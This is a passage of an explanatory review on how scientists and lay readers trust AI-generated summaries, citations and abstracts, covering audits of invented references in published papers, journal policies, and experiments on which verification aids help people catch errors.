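Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase is less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the difference between one citation and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, or only about 0.13 points above no citations. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but an increase of 0.13 would be weak evidence for this on its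 own, since its standard error is about 0.1 by a rough calculation from the group sizes.

The experiment's design supports their conclusion better than this comparison does. Each citation appeared as a number such as [1], and participants could see the web address only by hovering over it. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). For the other answers, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one, so it should have had the same effect. So most of the gap between relevant and random citations probably has another cause, such as chance differences between the groups.

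Participants who looked at random citations trusted those answers about as much as others trusted answers without citations (7.55 versus 7.73, a difference well within chance). They did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less. Participants who trusted an answer less were more likely to look at its citations, which fits the idea that people check what they already doubt. If scientists do the same, they will seldom check errors that seem plausible to them. However, the study measured stated trust in answers to everyday questions, and scientists may treat references differently.

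### How experts read AI-written abstracts

Researchers might be expected to notice when a text is polished but empty. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, January 2026) tested 69 readers with a background in machine learning, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. The study used 150 machine learning papers from before ChatGPT's release. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, edited each original abstract and also wrote a new one from the full paper. Half of the readers knew who had written each version, and the others had to guess.

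Readers correctly guessed how an abstract had been written in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would give with three options. They thought 20 of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts were written by people and recognised only three as AI-written. One reader attributed an AI-written abstract to "a well educated researcher", while another blamed a language model for complicated phrases that a person had written.

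Readers rated their agreement with statements about each abstract from −2 to 2. The table shows the estimated average for trust.

| Abstract | Authorship hidden | Authorship disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who did not know the source trusted the AI-written abstracts at least as much as the others, and showed no clear preference when they saw all three versions side by side. Among readers who knew the source, 55% preferred the AI-edited version. The preference for AI editing thus seems to depend on knowing the source, and may have little to do with the text.

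Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure increased trust in all three kinds of abstract, but the increase for fully AI-written ones was only 0.03 points, which is no evidence of a change. They acknowledge that earlier studies mostly found the opposite. For example, Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Many of the machine learning readers approved of using AI as long as authors disclosed it, so they may have taken disclosure as a sign of honesty.

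Exact figures also affected how credible an abstract seemed. One reader said an abstract without numbers was not trustworthy, and another thought numbers made AI authorship less likely. Both are poor rules for judging AI output, since models can easily make up statistics, such as the 27% in the summary of Illingworth's poetry study.

Closer reading may make a text less appealing. Readers studied one of three versions of a text in detail and answered questions about it before seeing all three. They then chose the version they had studied only 22% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Akpinar and colleagues attribute this to the closer reading, although readers may also have preferred something new.

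### Readers who distrust AI text

Some readers are skeptical of AI writing. Many readers in the same study complained that the AI-written abstracts used technical vocabulary to hide a lack of substance. Akpinar and colleagues also cite a study by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers found AI-assisted papers more polished but less substantive, and gave them less credit when they suspected AI use. In other research they cite, people rated identical texts much higher when they were labeled "Human" rather than "AI".

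This distrust protects readers only if they direct it at false statements. The machine learning experts could not tell which abstracts AI had written, so suspicion based on style would have led them to distrust human and AI writing alike. Even a reader who always recognised AI text would not know which of its sentences were false, and might reject correct ones. Complaints that AI summaries are shallow are more useful, because a reader can see that an abstract reports no results. But a detailed summary can still misreport the paper. Akpinar and colleagues did not test for such errors, since their readers judged the abstracts without reading the papers.

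### Whether people question finished work less

Most experiments on these cues ask people to rate texts they did not request. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), in which "fluency" means skill in using AI, gives some evidence from ordinary use. Anthropic had one of its models classify users' behaviour in 9,830 conversations with Claude from a week in January 2026. Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, code or an app, in 12.3% of them.

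Users in these conversations gave more instructions but questioned the result less. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. They were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

This may be because people take a finished look as a sign that the work is sound. Anthropic offers this explanation, but also notes that factual accuracy may matter less in tasks such as designing an interface, and that users may test code or show a draft to a colleague outside the conversation. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also cover all kinds of users and documents, so they are only suggestive about scientists who read literature reviews.

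### The illusion of understanding

Readers can be wrong about how well they understand a subject even if every statement they read is correct. This is the main concern of the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett, who argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could lead scientists to "produce more but understand less".

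They examine four roles that scientists imagine for AI. The one closest to a research assistant is the "Oracle", which reads and summarises more literature than any person could. They warn of three illusions:

- **Explanatory depth.** Scientists think they understand something in more depth than they do.
- **Exploratory breadth.** They think they are considering every hypothesis they could test, when they are considering only those that suit AI tools.
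- **Objectivity.** They think that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people were more likely to trust AI on tasks that seemed objective, required deliberation or were difficult, and when their workload was high. Scientific work fits this description well. According to *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, a Scientific American interview with the two researchers, they also draw on findings that people who use a search engine can mistake access to information for knowledge, and that students who answer test questions with an AI assistant overestimate how well they understand the topic.

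These findings make the illusion of explanatory depth plausible, but they do not show how common it is among scientists who use AI research assistants. Messeri and Crockett reviewed about 100 papers, manuscripts, conference proceedings and books, according to HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*, and did not run their own experiment. They also predict that AI will narrow the range of questions and methods in science, which researchers could test by comparing fields that adopt AI at different speeds.

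Other parts of the argument depend on conceptual questions that accuracy tests cannot settle, such as what counts as understanding and whether any tool can be free of a point of view. These questions are also why Messeri and Crockett think better models will not remove the risk. Even if a model never made things up, people could still read its clear summary and wrongly think they understood the evidence.

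Scientists have always relied on knowledge they do not fully understand, and relying on summaries is not bad in itself. A doctor who follows a Cochrane review has usually not read the trials behind it, and nobody calls that an illusion. Messeri and Crockett accept that science depends on this division of labour, and say they do not oppose all use of AI in research. They are concerned that people lose track of what they know themselves and what they have taken on trust, and so misjudge their own understanding. The fact that scientists have always relied on others' knowledge does not answer that concern. The concern matters less for some tasks, however. Someone who uses an assistant to copy sample sizes into a table does not need a deeper understanding of each number.

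AI might broaden what each scientist considers, but variety across a field could still shrink if everyone's assistant finds the same papers and stresses the same points. An assistant can find papers in neighbouring fields that its user would never have opened, and scientists rated OpenScholar's answers higher for coverage than those of human experts. However, Kim and colleagues' study of peer review gives some reason for concern about variety, since AI reviewers repeated one another's criticisms far more often than people did.

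To test the illusion of explanatory depth directly, researchers could have scientists learn about a topic from either an AI summary or the papers it summarizes. The scientists would rate their own understanding, then answer questions that require explaining the evidence. If Messeri and Crockett are right, those who read the summary would overrate their understanding more, even if the summary contained no errors.

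## Whether researchers check, and what rules requiring it achieve

Scientists who know that fluent text can mislead them can still protect themselves by opening the sources. Journals, preprint servers and the makers of AI research assistants all count on them to do so. In interviews, researchers mostly say they do. Observational studies of researchers at work find more gaps in their checking, and thousands of published papers cite works that do not exist.

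### What researchers say and what they do

Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight researchers who use AI for academic writing, in fields from computer science to English. The researchers said they did not trust AI to find or summarise related work and checked its output by hand. One, who used language models daily, said, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't." This researcher checked by copying titles from ChatGPT into Google Scholar, which exposes only invented papers.

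Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched researchers work instead of relying on their own accounts of how they work. Eleven PhD students and five postdoctoral researchers each spent half an hour on a task they had already planned to do with a language model, such as finding literature or summarising a paper, while sharing their screens and thinking aloud. Visani Scozzi and colleagues told them beforehand that the study was about looking for information, and mentioned checking only afterwards.

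Nine of the 16 said they did not trust language models, but those who distrusted the models did not always check their output. Six put off checking until they needed the information for their own work, such as a paper or thesis. Six noticed mistakes and accepted them anyway. One saw that a summary gave the wrong version of GPT-4 and decided that it "kind of doesn't matter". Letting that error go may have been a sensible way to save time.

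Participants also tended to check summaries when they least needed to. When a summary of a paper they knew conflicted with what they remembered, they went back to the source. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, although a reader who does not know a paper is unlikely to notice an error any other way.

Some of the checks failed. One participant asked a model for sources three times and received invented references in a convincing academic format. Another discarded a paper because the research search tool Consensus had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. A third looked up only one of four quotations and judged it correct after finding its two halves in separate sentences of the paper.

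Sixteen people are too few to show how often researchers check, and half an hour is too short to show whether they ever make the checks they postpone. Researchers probably skip checks more often in ordinary work than Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed in these sessions. People may take more care when someone is watching, and the team says it could not see most of the quick, unspoken decisions not to check.

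Participants in another think-aloud study put much effort into checking, but many of the details they checked were of little use for judging faithfulness. Gautam and Choi (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, had 15 researchers explore a topic with Elicit and with Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation links. The participants could not see how the tools had chosen or summarised papers, so they relied on other signs of quality, such as whether they knew the authors. Eight checked names, years and citations by hand, often more than once.

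Large surveys add little evidence on whether researchers check, because they tend to measure attitudes. Gautam and Choi cite a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in which over half worried about over-reliance, bias and fraud, but a worried researcher may still not open the source. Logs of what users open would be better evidence. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study looked at the citations for about one answer in ten, but they were asking everyday questions. Companies that make research assistants could produce the equivalent figure for scientists by counting how often users open the source passage for a table cell before exporting the table.

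### Approval steps in CoSLR

Software can pause until the user approves a step. CoSLR, a research prototype for systematic reviews from Tampere University in Finland, does this three times. The user has to approve the search strategy, choose the papers to include and approve the final report.

Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, had 63 people, mostly students or researchers in software engineering, try CoSLR for about 15 minutes each. Participants then rated on a five-point scale how far they trusted the generated summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two (35%) chose one of the two highest ratings, 22 were neutral and 19 chose one of the two lowest. The 95% confidence interval for the 35% is about 24% to 47%.

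This measures stated trust. Islam and colleagues did not observe whether anyone checked anything, and they warn against concluding that the 22 would skip verification. Some participants may have understood "additional" to mean checks beyond the three compulsory ones. Nobody completed a real review in 15 minutes, and the researchers did not measure the accuracy of CoSLR's output, so it is unclear whether the high ratings were justified. The study also had no group that used the software without approval steps, so it cannot show whether the steps changed anyone's trust.

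The design of the steps is more informative than the ratings, because a single confirmation passes each step and a user who has read every paper leaves the same record as one who has read none. Islam and colleagues suggest asking users to do more where an error would do the most damage, such as opening a cited source or checking particular claims against it. Many participants might accept this, at least in principle, since 69.8% said they would like more opportunities to intervene manually.

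### Counting references that do not exist

Published papers provide evidence that does not depend on what researchers say or how they behave when watched. If a paper cites a work that does not exist, nobody opened that work before publication.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each cited title in two large indexes and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove items that were probably not academic works and to repair titles that software had misread. This left 1.54% without a match, which they looked for in Google Scholar.

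Some real references always fail a search like this because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the total number of invented references instead of labelling individual ones. They measured the share without a match before language models came into wide use, when it was fairly stable, and counted only the later excess. In essence, if *N* is the number of references, *u* the share without a match and *u*₀ the earlier share, the estimated number of invented references is *N*(*u* − *u*₀). The results for August 2025 were as follows.

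| Source of papers | Invented, as a share of all references | Estimated number in the month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The monthly numbers add up to 12,738. The researchers reached the study's best-known figure, 146,932 invented references in 2025, by assuming that the trend continued to the end of the year. Almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they sampled 10% of papers.

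The method could overestimate the problem if real references also became harder to match after 2022, for instance because people cited more works that the indexes miss. It could also underestimate the problem, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers in Google Scholar cited it, and an invented reference that other papers have copied would meet that criterion. AI use seems to be a major cause of the rise, since arXiv subfields with more AI-assisted writing also had more invented references (correlation 0.44).

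Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited references one by one and published the results as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

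Both audits found that invented references rose sharply from mid-2024, but their totals differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many in PubMed Central in a single month as Topaz's team found in more than three years. At about 51 references per paper, Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% comes to nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, while Topaz's team counted about 57 per 10,000 in early 2026.

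Topaz's figure is almost certainly too low. His team started with more than 125 million references but verified only 97.1 million, leaving out at least 28 million. According to a reader's comment on Retraction Watch's article, these lacked a working identifier, as one would expect of invented references. Some of the 4,046 references labelled as invented may also be real. Topaz told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the system's accuracy was 91%. If this means that 91% of the references it labelled as invented really were, about 360 were not. Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of research integrity, called the findings serious but told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.

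### What an invented reference shows about checking

Topaz began the audit after an invented reference nearly got into one of his own papers. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that such tools make things up, had checked all the citations. A few weeks after he submitted it, the journal asked about one of them, a source the chatbot had added that did not exist. "I felt deeply embarrassed," he told Fortune (2026). He does not make clear in his accounts whether the chatbot added the reference after his last check or whether he overlooked it. The first possibility is easy to guard against in principle, by checking the references again after the AI's last change.

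An invented reference in print is good evidence that the last check of that reference failed or never took place. It is much weaker evidence about how often researchers check. Suppose that a share *g* of the references in new papers comes from language models, that a share *f* of these is invented, and that authors, reviewers and editors catch a share *d* of the invented ones. The share of published references that are invented is then

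*gf*(1 − *d*).

An audit of published references cannot by itself show how much researchers check, because the same result can arise with careful checking or with none. If models supply 5% of references, 20% of those are invented and people catch 90% of the invented ones, then 0.1% of published references will be invented. The result is also 0.1% if only 2% of the references that models supply are invented and nobody checks. Experiments do not much narrow the range of plausible rates of invention. Those that Zhao and colleagues cite, from 2023 to 2025, put the invented share of model-supplied references anywhere between 19.9% and 91.4%, depending on the model and task.

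For the same reason, the rise since 2024 does not show that researchers have become more careless. More of them may be getting references from AI. The count could also fall without any improvement in checking if models stop inventing references. In late November 2026, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past".

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and reports that none of 3,030 responses contained a formal citation unless the prompt asked for one. An invented reference therefore usually suggests that someone asked a model for references and did not look them up. Topaz's experience is an exception, perhaps because his text already had references when the chatbot revised it.

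Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were spread thinly over many papers, but were more common in papers by small teams and by authors with few earlier publications. Last authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. Less experienced authors may recognise fewer of the titles in their field, and a small team has fewer people to notice a mistake. But both groups may also use AI more, and the audit cannot distinguish between these explanations.

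Topaz's audit found 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, so part of this gap would exist even if their authors checked each reference just as carefully. The higher rate is still bad for readers, who use reviews instead of reading the original studies.

Neither audit covers references that exist but do not support the claims they are cited for. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that invented references are the "tip of the iceberg" and that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are a bigger problem. This seems right, though how much bigger is unknown. Authors who looked up a title to confirm that a paper exists may still not have checked what it says.

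### Rules that make authors responsible

Most rules about AI in research assign blame for errors. Since 2023, arXiv has told authors that they are fully responsible for the contents of their papers, however they produced them. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence took a similar position on systematic reviews in a 2025 joint position statement. Reviewers who use AI remain responsible for the review and must keep it under human oversight and report any use in which AI makes or suggests judgements.

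A rule like this requires authors to sign a declaration, but they can sign it whether they have opened every source or none, and a reader cannot tell which. Even the CoSLR paper ends with a statement that its authors "reviewed, verified and revised" all AI-assisted text and analyses. They may well have done so, but the statement gives no details of what they compared with what.

Cochrane's older requirement that two people extract outcome data independently is much closer to a real check. Someone who has not read the paper will have trouble matching the answers of a colleague who has, unless both start from the same model's answers.

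There is little sign that declarations have changed what authors do. He and Bu (2026), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, found that AI-assisted writing had grown about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one. Most of the policies required authors to disclose their use of AI, but only 76 of some 75,000 papers published since 2023 did so. The study did not measure checking, so authors may have checked their sources carefully without mentioning the AI. On arXiv, however, the share of invented references rose to 0.39% while its rule on responsibility was in force. The share might have risen further without the rule, but there is no comparable server without one to test this.

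Holding researchers responsible for errors also does not help when their method of checking cannot find them. In November 2025 a Springer Nature pharmaceutical journal published a paper citing a made-up article attributed to Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch. The journal's editor-in-chief said that two of the authors had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*. The journal had also run two programs that look for plagiarism and AI-generated text, and both had found nothing, but none of these checks established whether the cited article existed.

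Editors, like other authors, can let fake references into their own work. In November 2026 Taylor & Francis retracted an opinion piece that the editors of one of its education journals had published in their own journal. The editors could not explain how several fake references had got into it (Retraction Watch, *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references*, 2026).

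### Moderation, peer review and automatic screening

arXiv moderators reject some submissions with the help of automated tools. Zhao and colleagues compared 30,981 rejected manuscripts with accepted ones and found that the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high among the rejected. But they estimate that 78.8% of all invented references still got past moderation, even though many people assume that someone checks references before publication. Auditing reference lists is not the moderators' job, so they probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults that tend to occur alongside invented references.

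Journals removed few of the invented references in the preprints they published. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Peer review may work somewhat better than this suggests, because the sample leaves out papers that journals rejected, some of them perhaps for bad references. According to ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Topaz thinks it is unreasonable to expect reviewers to verify every reference and wants publishers to check them with software before peer review.

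Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it is investing in technology and specialist staff to catch problematic citations. It sends papers with suspicious references back to their authors, and usually rejects a paper if more than a small proportion of its references are suspicious. PLOS said it was exploring options for screening references across its journals.

Screening of this kind is a real check, because software searches for each title whether or not the author has signed anything. Its main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a program wrongly flags one real reference in 1,000 and each paper has 50 references. Among 277 papers, it would wrongly flag 13 or 14 references. If Topaz's rate for early 2026 is right, only one of those papers would contain an invented reference, so editors would learn to expect flagged papers to be fine. If Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is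 right, the same papers would contain about 37 invented references, and most alarms would be justified. The gap between the two audits therefore matters when deciding how much staff time to spend on flagged papers.

Screening will also become harder if the databases fill up with entries for fake works. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these that match no real publication. A program or a hurried author may take such an entry as proof that the work exists. Screening checks only whether a work exists, so a publisher that advertises it as "reference checking" may lead readers to think that someone has compared the claims with the sources.

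### Penalties and explanations

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, argued in a commentary on Topaz's audit that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference. They think this might lead authors to check their references more carefully. Topaz and David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health would instead base the decision on how much the results rely on the reference. Topaz would retract a paper like the one in his audit in which 18 of 30 references were invented, but prefers a correction when one or two are incidental to the findings. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references.

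Retracting a sound study over one incidental reference that does not exist would remove useful evidence from the literature. It would also punish authors for the error that is easiest to detect, but not for misreporting real papers. Bauchner and Rivara could reply that a penalty has to be simple to be credible, and that it is at least clear whether a reference exists.

At present, authors have little reason to fear either outcome. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers, or all but about 45. Many of the papers were recent, and some publishers may not have known about the problem. But publishers do not always correct the problems they know about. Retraction Watch reported in *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) that the paper with the made-up reference to Oransky's article had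 still not been updated after a year.

The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission needs a video in which one of them explains the work. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names.

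Explaining a proof on video is a stricter test than signing a statement, because someone who has not followed the proof will find it hard to explain, and other specialists can watch the attempt. Still, authors could learn to present an AI-written argument without testing each step, and they could explain the main idea well while citing papers they have never opened. A closer equivalent for a literature review would be to have authors explain why they gave one study more weight than another, which is difficult without having read both.

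The rules do not seem to have deterred many people. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences. The number might have been higher without the rules, given how much AI has sped up work in the field. It will also be hard to tell later whether the videos made authors more careful, because the conference introduced them together with the limit on submissions and the public list of names.

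## Which aids help people catch errors

Rules can require scientists to check AI output, but they do not make errors easier to find. Makers of AI research assistants try to make errors easier to find by adding aids beside each answer, such as a link to the paper, a few passages from it, an explanation or a warning. Researchers have tested most of these aids in experiments, usually with members of the public. Several aids work mainly by making people more suspicious of all answers, including correct ones, and AI explanations can make errors harder to catch.

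### The full article, three passages or an AI explanation

An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO closely resembles checking an extraction table. A language model extracted five facts from each of three articles on threatened animals in *The Conversation*, a website where researchers write for the public. The facts included where the study took place, what threatens the animal and what the researchers found. All 15 answers were right, so the team had the model write a plausible wrong version of each. Participants saw a mix of right and wrong answers, about 30% of them wrong.

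The 162 participants, all members of the US public, each marked 15 answers as correct or incorrect. One group had the full article as a PDF. Another saw only the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked closest to the answer, and a third saw only a language model's explanation.

| Aid | Time per answer | Accuracy of judgements | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 72% |
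| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83% | 65% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 87% |

The small differences in accuracy between the three aids could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and participants felt about equally sure of their judgements with each. The AI explanation saved 20 seconds per answer compared with the article, but people who saw it accepted 87% of the answers when only about 70% were right.

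The detection rate, the share of wrong answers that people caught, follows from accuracy and acceptance. Let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong, *A* the share of judgements that are right, *R* the share of answers that people accept and *D* the detection rate. Right answers that people accept count towards both *A* and *R*, so they cancel out when one subtracts *R* from *A*. What remains is the wrong answers caught minus the wrong answers missed:

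*A* − *R* = *wD* − *w*(1 − *D*), and therefore *D* = ½ + (*A* − *R*)/(2*w*).

For the AI explanation, the unrounded figures give 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865)/0.6 = 0.405, or about 41%. The same method gives the share of right answers that people rejected and the share of errors among the answers they accepted.

| Aid | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
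| Full article | 74% | 9% | 11% |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 9% |
| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 21% |

The detection rates would change by less than four percentage points if the true share of wrong answers were anywhere between 27% and 33%. They are also consistent with Irons and colleagues' separate analysis of the wrong answers, in which people with the AI explanation did worse than people with the article by 1.18 standard deviations and worse than people with the passages by 1.78.

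Overall accuracy obscures the difference because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. Out of 100 answers, people with the AI explanation missed 18 of the 30 errors and rejected one of the 70 right answers, for a total of 19 mistakes. People with the article missed 8 errors and rejected 6 right answers, for a total of 14. In a literature review, accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because the wrong answer ends up in the review, while a scientist who rejects a right answer loses the time it takes to look it up again.

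The AI explanation thus reduced under-reliance but greatly increased over-reliance. The passages had the opposite effect on a smaller scale. Compared with the article, they raised both the share of errors caught and the share of right answers rejected by about seven points, as one would expect if people had just become more suspicious. Their clear advantage over the article is saving time.

The study's design probably made the AI explanation look less helpful than it could be. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but the researchers had told the model to justify the answer. For some wrong answers, it explained why they were wrong instead. The 41% therefore shows how people do when an AI told to defend an answer is presented as checking it. A model that looks for errors may help more, as the AI fact-checkers in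 Huang and colleagues' study did.

An assistant can also present the case against its own answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that chose its explanations based on how much the user trusted it. When trust was low, it showed reasons for its answer, and under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. When trust was high, it showed reasons for a different answer where it had any, and over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. These figures do not measure whether the supporting reasons also led distrustful users to accept more wrong answers, or whether the opposing reasons led trusting users to reject more right ones.

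In the CSIRO experiment, the choice of aid mattered most for answers that combined several facts, such as a list of threats or a summary of the findings. For short facts like the location of a study, accuracy was similar with all three aids. For the combined answers, people with the article were more accurate than people with the AI explanation, by 0.57 standard deviations. They also did somewhat better than people with the passages, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Irons and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. If the pattern holds, the shorter aids help least with the statements that AI research assistants most often get wrong.

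The detection rates may not apply to scientists. The participants had no stake in the data, and Irons and colleagues think professional curators may be less inclined to accept an AI's explanation. The analysis also left out articles for which a participant had hardly opened the aid, so the rates describe people who looked at it, and a scientist in a hurry may not look.

### What makes an aid worth using

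Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. In their main example, if an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's advice and explanations. In all five cases where the explanation made the answer verifiable, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it also happened without the explanation, when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations made an answer verifiable, and the outcomes were already public,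 so knowing them could have influenced those decisions.

This account fits the CSIRO experiment well. A reader can confirm an answer with a passage from the article, but with the AI explanation the reader mostly has to trust a second model. Fok and Weld also point out that verification may work in only one direction, since a path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. Similarly, a passage that states an answer confirms it, but if three passages do not mention the answer, the rest of the article still might. That could be why people with the passages rejected 16% of the right answers.

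Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people check an AI's answer when doing so seems worth the effort. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to identify which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%.

- **Difficulty of the task.** In small and medium mazes, drawing the AI's path did not noticeably change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, where solving the puzzle alone took a lot of work, it made them accept fewer wrong exits and raised overall accuracy.
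- **Difficulty of the explanation.** Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version.
- **Reward.** People accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

Overall accuracy rose in the largest mazes, so the drawn path did more than make people suspicious. The reward led people to check more carefully even though the explanation had not changed, an effect that Fok and Weld's account does not fully cover.

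A check is worth making when it takes less time than *pDL*, where *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong, *D* is the chance that the check exposes the error, and *L* is the time the person would later lose to the error. Suppose that an error would lose her ten minutes, and that checking the passages takes 33 seconds and catches 81% of errors. When 30% of the answers are wrong, a check avoids 146 seconds of lost time on average and is clearly worth making. When 5% are wrong, it avoids only 24 seconds, less than the check takes, so a person who thinks only of her own time will skip it.

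Aids therefore have to become quicker to use as research assistants become more accurate, or people will stop using them. People can also misjudge whether a check is worthwhile. Fluent text may make errors seem less likely than they are, and much of the harm from an error in a published review falls on its readers rather than on the person who decides whether to check.

### Sources and visible contradictions

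A link to a source lets users check an answer, but only if they open it and find the right place. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how much such links help. They had 308 US adults each answer eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an invented AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, and some with both or neither.

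| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without any aid, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people answer incorrectly. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. Sources alone lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points. Agreement with right answers rose by six points, though chance could explain that rise. This is fairly good evidence that sources can reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance.

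The best choice of aids depends on how often the AI is right. On these figures, people would answer more questions correctly with sources alone if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time, and with both sources and an explanation if it were right more often. Even then, they would accept more of its wrong answers with the explanation than without it.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and people opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had links. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful. Even so, people who had opened a source accepted the wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time. The links led to whole web pages, and a passage containing the relevant sentence might have helped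 more.

The links in this experiment were real and relevant, unlike the random citations that Ding and colleagues attached to some answers. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and these participants checked sources 63.8% of the time. They may have checked more often than the participants in this experiment partly because they knew someone was watching.

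Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the gap may be partly due to other features of those three questions. No explanation for a right answer contained one, so the experiment cannot show whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers.

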